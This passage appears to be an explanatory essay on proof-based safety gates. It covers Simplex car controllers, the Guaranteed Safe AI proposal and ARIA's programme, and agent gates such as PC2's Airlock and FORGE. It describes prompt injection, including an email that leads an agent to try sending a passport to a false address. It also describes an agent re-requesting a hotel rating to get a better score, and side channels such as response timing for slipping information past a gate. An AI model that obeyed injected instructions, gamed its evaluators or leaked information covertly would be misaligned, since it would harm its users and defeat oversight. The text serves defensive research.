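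The simple controller is a conservative default, and each command from the complex one is a relaxation. Before a command takes effect, a variant called black-box Simplex checks that the simple controller could still recover afterwards. In the braking example, the recovery region is every state with h ≥ 0. Suppose the complex controller commands coasting at 20 m/s and the check runs every tenth of a second. Each step reduces h by 2 metres, so three steps take it from 6.7 to 0.7. A fourth would make h negative, so the simple controller brakes instead.

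Simplex doesn't require the complex controller to produce evidence. But both controllers get the gap d from the same perception software, so if the software misses the obstacle, neither of them brakes. Certified control removes that software from the trusted computing base, though the sensors, the brakes and the code that operates them remain in it.

Both designs also need a safe fallback. An operating system can refuse a packet filter without danger, but a moving car always has to do something, and hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a controller bug could prevent a good certificate and so trigger braking when the road is clear. Incompleteness can therefore be harmful here, because a wrong rejection triggers the fallback, which may itself cause an accident.

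Other drivers are also part of the model. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out minimum requirements for every self-driving car. Under its rules, no accident happens if everyone on the road meets their responsibilities. In the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a commenter suggested calling such results "provable safety modulo assumptions". Jackson and colleagues add that the 2017 rules, too, rely on the car's full perception system.

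### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this approach to advanced AI in general. An AI system would not act on the world directly. Its outputs would first have to pass a check with three parts:

- **The world model** describes what would happen as a result of an output. For the car, it contains the equations of motion, the braking force and the delay.
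- **The safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable. For the car, it requires that the gap never reach zero while the car is moving.
- **The verifier** checks that the output satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Nora Ammann, who helps run a research programme based on this idea, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation. Such a model allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for some things that can't. A cautious model of the car might specify only that the brakes decelerate it by at least 4 m/s² after a delay of at most half a second. In the worst case the car then needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. The gate would reject a 40-metre gap even on a dry road where the car could stop in 34, but the guarantee would hold on both dry and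 moderately wet roads.

The guarantee can also be a limit on a probability, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. That limit is still calculated from the model, so it is only as reliable as the model.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has backed the idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme, led by David Dalrymple, started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as energy and transport.

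ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan shortly before applications closed and moved its £18 million to the tools. In November, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the needed capabilities, and that they would probably choose none of the applicants.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though projects from the first round will finish. The team on one of them interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The main applications are now in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Ammann has become programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

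Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, and countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through a gate of this kind. Neither reason is that world models proved too hard to build. The plan keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and for some of them it describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much like Simplex. But without the second round, the programme will produce less evidence about physical systems than it set out to.

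### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Dickson adds that self-driving cars do not come with a guarantee that they won't crash, despite years of investment.

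Ammann replies that a model can leave out most details and still be useful. Her example is a table-tennis robot that trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but simulating it with three springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes that this model has no certified error bound, so the example is evidence that a simplified model can be useful, but not that its accuracy can be guaranteed.

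Biology is harder. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposes proving something narrower, that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This requires modelling only tiny patches of cell membrane, but requiring such a proof would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The proof also wouldn't cover every danger that Dickson mentions, such as someone inserting a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes the biological modelling that such proposals need as "wildly past the state of the art".

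Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests leaving biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. This seems much more achievable, because the world model has to describe only the machine and possible attacks on it. The list is a conservative default, and the board still has to judge whether a new sequence is harmful before adding it.

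Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them and not one with a hidden defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, and her 2026 plan lists this problem as needing further work.

Some of the disagreement is about how strong a guarantee the proposal would provide. Dickson says its supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that the specification may contain probabilities of harm. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the world with the model's predictions while the system runs and switch to a backup if they differ. One critic replies that such monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

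That reply applies to an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on the model. A monitor can help detect when the model is wrong, but it has to do so early enough. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the expected 6. This may not show until the car brakes hard, when 40 metres is already too short. A backup controller would not help, because it uses the same brakes. The monitor would have to measure the road's grip beforehand, or the model would have to assume 4 m/s² from the start.

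Both sides accept that proofs about simplified models can be useful. Dickson expects them to help make cars and drones safer. Ammann thinks the approach works best in fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids, and is unsuitable for chatbots. They disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI arises in such fields. Dickson thinks most serious threats involve people, whose reactions nobody can model precisely.

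Ammann proposes limiting how much an AI system can communicate. If the system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can choose only whether to give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. A commenter pointed out that the system might also convey information through its response time or energy use.

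## Requiring a proof for each action of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to send email, make payments or book hotels. A gate for such an agent needs a smaller model of the world than a gate for a car, because the tools are programs and records hold much of what matters, such as how much money is committed or who has received a document. The agent may still do the wrong thing because it makes a mistake, serves a company whose interests differ from the user's, or follows a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page.

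*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea behind proof-carrying code to single actions. In its framework, PC2, the agent attaches a proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof in Lean and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints, which must hold at every moment:

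- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, which both parties chose when they signed. The Airlock also holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. It pays the agency once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

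In an example session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again to try to get a better one, the Airlock returns the recorded 5. Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to a false address, and the agent tries to do so. The Airlock rejects this call because the address is not on the approved list, so it does not need to recognise the email as an attack.

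### What the agent has to prove

The contract describes the situation as a state, which here includes the money committed, the bookings, the ratings and the recipients of the passport. The agent sees only part of the state, called its view. For each tool, the contract has a model that lists the states a call might lead to, including states partway through the call and states that result from other people's changes.

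Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the constraints, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the model, a call with input i that starts in state s can pass through state s′. If the agent's view is v, the obligation is

∀s: (View(s) = v and C(s)) ⇒ [∃s′ D(i, s, s′) and ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))],

where s ranges over the states in which the contract is running. In words, take any state that satisfies the constraints and matches what the agent sees. From there, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must satisfy the constraints.

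Requiring at least one outcome prevents an action from passing merely because the model lists no outcomes for it. For example, if the booking model did not cover negative prices, it would list no outcomes for a booking at −500 euros, and "every outcome satisfies the constraints" would be trivially true. The requirement also lets the contract add conditions to a tool. The model of the payment tool allows outcomes only if the trip is complete, so the agent cannot collect the fee without proving that the trip is complete.

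Now suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second night at a hotel rated 8. Its request includes a price cap. The Airlock adds the cap to a ledger before it asks the payment provider to authorise the charge, so in the model the ledger can end at either the old total or the old total plus the cap.

- With a cap of 1,050 euros, the total is either 900 or 1,950. Both are within 2,000, so the obligation is true and easy to prove.
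- With a cap of 1,150 euros, the total is either 900 or 2,050. The second breaks the constraint, so the obligation is false and has no proof.

The second proof would fail even if the room cost only 1,000 euros, because it has to cover the highest charge the cap permits. The ledger counts caps instead of receipts because a hotel can charge the card before any receipt arrives. If the ledger counted receipts, the agent could authorise several expensive bookings while the recorded total stayed at 900.

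A less informative view makes more safe calls unprovable. If the agent could see only that the total was between 850 and 950 euros, its proof would have to hold for a total of 950. It could still prove that the booking with a cap of 1,050 was safe, but not one with a cap of 1,080, even though that booking would bring the real total to at most 1,980.

The proof also does not show that the booking is a good idea. The booking capped at 1,050 euros leaves 50 euros for the third night, so the agent may have made the trip impossible to complete. Even then, the constraints would hold, and the family would get the 300 euros back when the contract expired.

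### When the state changes before the call runs

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change in the meantime. The Airlock cannot freeze everything, because it does not control prices or incoming mail. It therefore keeps running its own control step between calls. This step usually only waits, but if waiting longer could break a constraint, it corrects the problem or ends the contract.

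In its request, the agent names the view it used and a number n, the most control steps that may pass before the call runs. The agent must then prove that the call is safe in every state reachable within n control steps from any state matching the view. The request lapses if more than n steps pass or if another tool call runs first, and each accepted proof authorises only one call.

Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros on cloud computing and the bill is already 60. Jobs that are already running add at most 2 euros per control step. The agent wants to make a call that can raise the bill by at most 35 euros while it runs. With n = 2, the bill could reach 64 before the call and 99 afterwards, so the obligation is true. With n = 3, it could reach 66 and then 101, so the obligation is false. If finding and checking a proof takes three steps, the agent has to request something cheaper.

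A larger n gives the agent more time but also requires it to prove more. The contract designer faces a similar trade-off because jobs keep charging until they have shut down. For this reason, the contract in a similar example by Ciliberto and colleagues reserves enough money to stop all running jobs and forbids any call from spending it.

### What the theorems guarantee

The central theorem is that the constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument is by induction on the operations. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraints. If an operation begins in such a state, either the agent's proof or a proof supplied at the start shows that every state the operation can pass through satisfies them too, so the next operation also begins in such a state.

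Further theorems extend this guarantee from the Airlock's records to the world. In the budget example, the hotel's actual charge is at most the limit the payment provider enforces, that limit is at most the amount in the ledger, and the ledger's total is at most 2,000. The actual charges are therefore at most 2,000 as well. The full result rests on seven assumptions, each of which could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
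|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound. | A bug in Lean lets the agent prove that 2,050 ≤ 2,000. |
| The models cover everything the tools can do to the state. | One booking call adds two entries to the ledger, but the model allows only one. |
| The control step keeps to the constraints. | It waits too long and misses a deadline. |
| The Airlock follows its procedure. | It checks the proof for one booking and makes another. |
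| The records stay true of the world. | The payment provider allows a charge of 1,100 euros despite a cap of 1,050. |
| The constraints provide the protection that the parties want. | The contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The agent has a copy of the card number. |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, so the parties can assess the system once and then use it with any agent. But much of what went wrong in earlier sections would violate these assumptions, including soundness bugs in Lean and policies that did not match what people meant. To reduce the risk from soundness bugs, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several checkers to accept each proof.

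The rating tool shows how a contract can include a judgment that nobody can formalise. The Airlock can prove that the agreed model gave a hotel an 8, but not that the hotel deserves it, and a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Secrecy is also limited, because if the agent's own language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, even if every tool call has a proof.

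### Gates that decide by fixed rules

Most other gates for agents do not require proofs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one such gate, FORGE, which checks each action beforehand against rules written in the logic language Datalog. One rule blocks any email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and secret data.

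FORGE applies this rule by keeping a graph of what may have influenced what. Suppose an agent reads a document from a vendor, then an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The graph links the email to both documents, so the rule blocks it. FORGE treats each message from the language model as depending on everything in the conversation so far. This catches indirect leaks, but it also blocks a harmless email if the agent has read both kinds of document earlier in the conversation.

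FORGE guarantees that no action runs if the rules forbid it, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are correct. Evaluating Datalog rules always produces an answer, and in tests on customer-service tasks the median decision took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks with prompt injections. They compared it with a baseline agent protected only by a prompting method.

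| | Prompting only | Prompting and FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 72.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. Under a stricter policy on information flow, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The effect depends on the rules and the setting. On customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. This may be because FORGE explains each refusal, which lets the agent correct its mistake.

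Ciliberto and colleagues describe two other kinds of gate. *Alignment Contracts* (2026) provides a restricted language for permitted effects, budgets and disclosures, in which a program can always decide whether a contract allows an event. A machine-checked theorem shows that the recorded events satisfy the contract whatever the agent does, but it does not cover what the agent writes in a permitted message. The second kind, a shield, analyses a model of the system to work out which actions are safe and blocks the others. It can take an action's later consequences into account, but only for models and safety conditions that its analysis can handle.

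The argument for requiring proofs instead of rules is that it is often easier to state what must not happen than to list every action that could cause it. "The car must not crash" is short, while a rule for when the car may accelerate has to account for speed, distance and much else. A simple rule may also forbid acceptable actions. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night trip within a budget of 2,000 euros, but it forbids spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the others, even though the total of 1,900 is within the budget.

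Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule can do better than their obligation, because any call that a safe rule admits has a true obligation, given the same view and the same models. If someone has proved that the rule is safe, the agent can use that proof to justify every call the rule admits.

The travel contract doesn't need this generality, though. A rule that adds the cap to the running total and compares the result with 2,000 allows exactly the right bookings, and the other two constraints only require looking up a rating or a recipient. Proofs are more useful when no program can decide every case. Suppose an agent wants to run a script that reorganises thousands of files, and the contract forbids deleting any file without a backup. No algorithm can decide for every possible script whether it obeys this rule, but the agent can write a script whose safety is easy to prove.

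Proofs also save the contract's author less work than the car example suggests. The author no longer has to write rules for accelerating, but still has to supply a model that covers everything the car might do. For an online service, that may mean predicting the behaviour of software that another company runs and can change without notice.

### Other designs that use proof checkers

*Type-Checked Compliance*, another 2026 proposal, translates financial policies into Lean and checks an agent's action before a trading or payment system receives it. Ciliberto and colleagues say it gives no argument covering the states an action passes through or connecting those states to the world.

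*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes 22 types of certificate for the software around a language model. For an agent's actions, the certificate shows that certain conditions hold before and after each step. Koomullil injected unsafe actions in a controlled file system, and the Lean-based gate blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The gate blocked none of the legitimate deletions and similar actions.

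Koomullil set a target of 95% before the test. The gate missed this target because the conditions did not cover some of the attacks, and the logs showed which clauses were missing.

Another of Koomullil's certificates blocks an answer that a model bases on retrieved documents if too many of the answer's claims contradict those documents. In a test on a public set of questions, it caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. But Lean checks only the calculation, and untrusted language software still has to determine whether a document contradicts a claim.

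*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) gates mathematical claims instead of actions. A language model writes an outline, such as "split into two cases, then use this lemma". A small trusted program turns the outline into obligations and proves each one by its own rules or checks a certificate from an outside solver. If an obligation fails, the model repairs only that part of the outline. An agent under PC2 could divide the work in the same way to prepare its proofs.

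The designs divide the work as follows:

| Design | What people have to write | How the gate decides | What the agent supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | rules about actions, past events and data sources | it evaluates the rules | only the action |
| Alignment Contracts | limits on effects, budgets and disclosures | it compares events with the limits | only the action |
| Shields | a system model and a safety condition | it analyses which actions are safe | only the action |
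| Koomullil's action certificates | conditions before and after each step | Lean checks the conditions | a structured description of the action |
| PC2 | constraints and a model of every tool | Lean checks a proof | the action and a proof |

### Whether AI systems can find the proofs

An agent that cannot find proofs is safe under PC2 but useless. Version 0.1 of the paper, from October 2026, comes with Lean proofs of its theory but no measurements of practical use, and the proofs in the travel session are schematic. Evidence on whether agents can find proofs in practice therefore has to come from elsewhere.

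Proofs for the travel contract should be easy to find. The budget obligation reduces to 900 + 1,050 ≤ 2,000, which Lean can prove automatically. Much of the harder reasoning only has to be done once. The developer of a payment tool can prove that a call never adds more than its cap to the ledger, and agents can then cite this lemma for every payment. Ordinary solvers can handle many routine obligations, as cvc5 did in the eBPF experiments.

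AI systems can also prove much harder statements. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly proved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, in the proof assistant Rocq. The attempt reportedly took 17.7 hours and about 1.9 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 190 million tokens per solved problem. Even at a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, each proof would cost about $190, which is far too much for approving a routine action such as booking a hotel room.

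AI systems have also written long proofs about software, which are closer to what an agent would need. The agents in Philipp's verification farm proved that its checkers meet their specifications. In another example, which Ciliberto and colleagues cite, Zoe Paraskevopoulou used a language model to develop a substantial Rocq proof that a compiler is correct.

These results show that a system can complete a long formal argument, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly and reliably it would prove routine obligations. A contest problem is usually short to state and requires a clever idea. An agent's obligation may instead involve long definitions and many cases without requiring a clever idea, and the proof has to be ready before the request expires.

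Results on benchmarks for shorter proofs are mixed. Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher proved 92% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics, but only 58% of those in LeanDojo, which draws its theorems from Lean's mathematical library. They note that many failures in formal proof come from not finding the right lemma or missing a side condition, rather than from difficult logic. An agent with many tool models could have the same trouble, unless each tool comes with the few lemmas its users need.

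An agent also needs a higher success rate than a contest entrant, because one task can require many calls. If it finds the proof for 98% of its safe calls, independently each time, it has a 36% chance of completing 50 calls without a failure. At 99.9%, the chance is 95%. After a failure, the agent may still finish the task by trying again or choosing an action that is easier to justify.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests lapse, and how much the whole system costs compared with other safeguards on the same tasks. They add that the study must report completed tasks as well as violations, because otherwise a gate that rejected every call would look successful.
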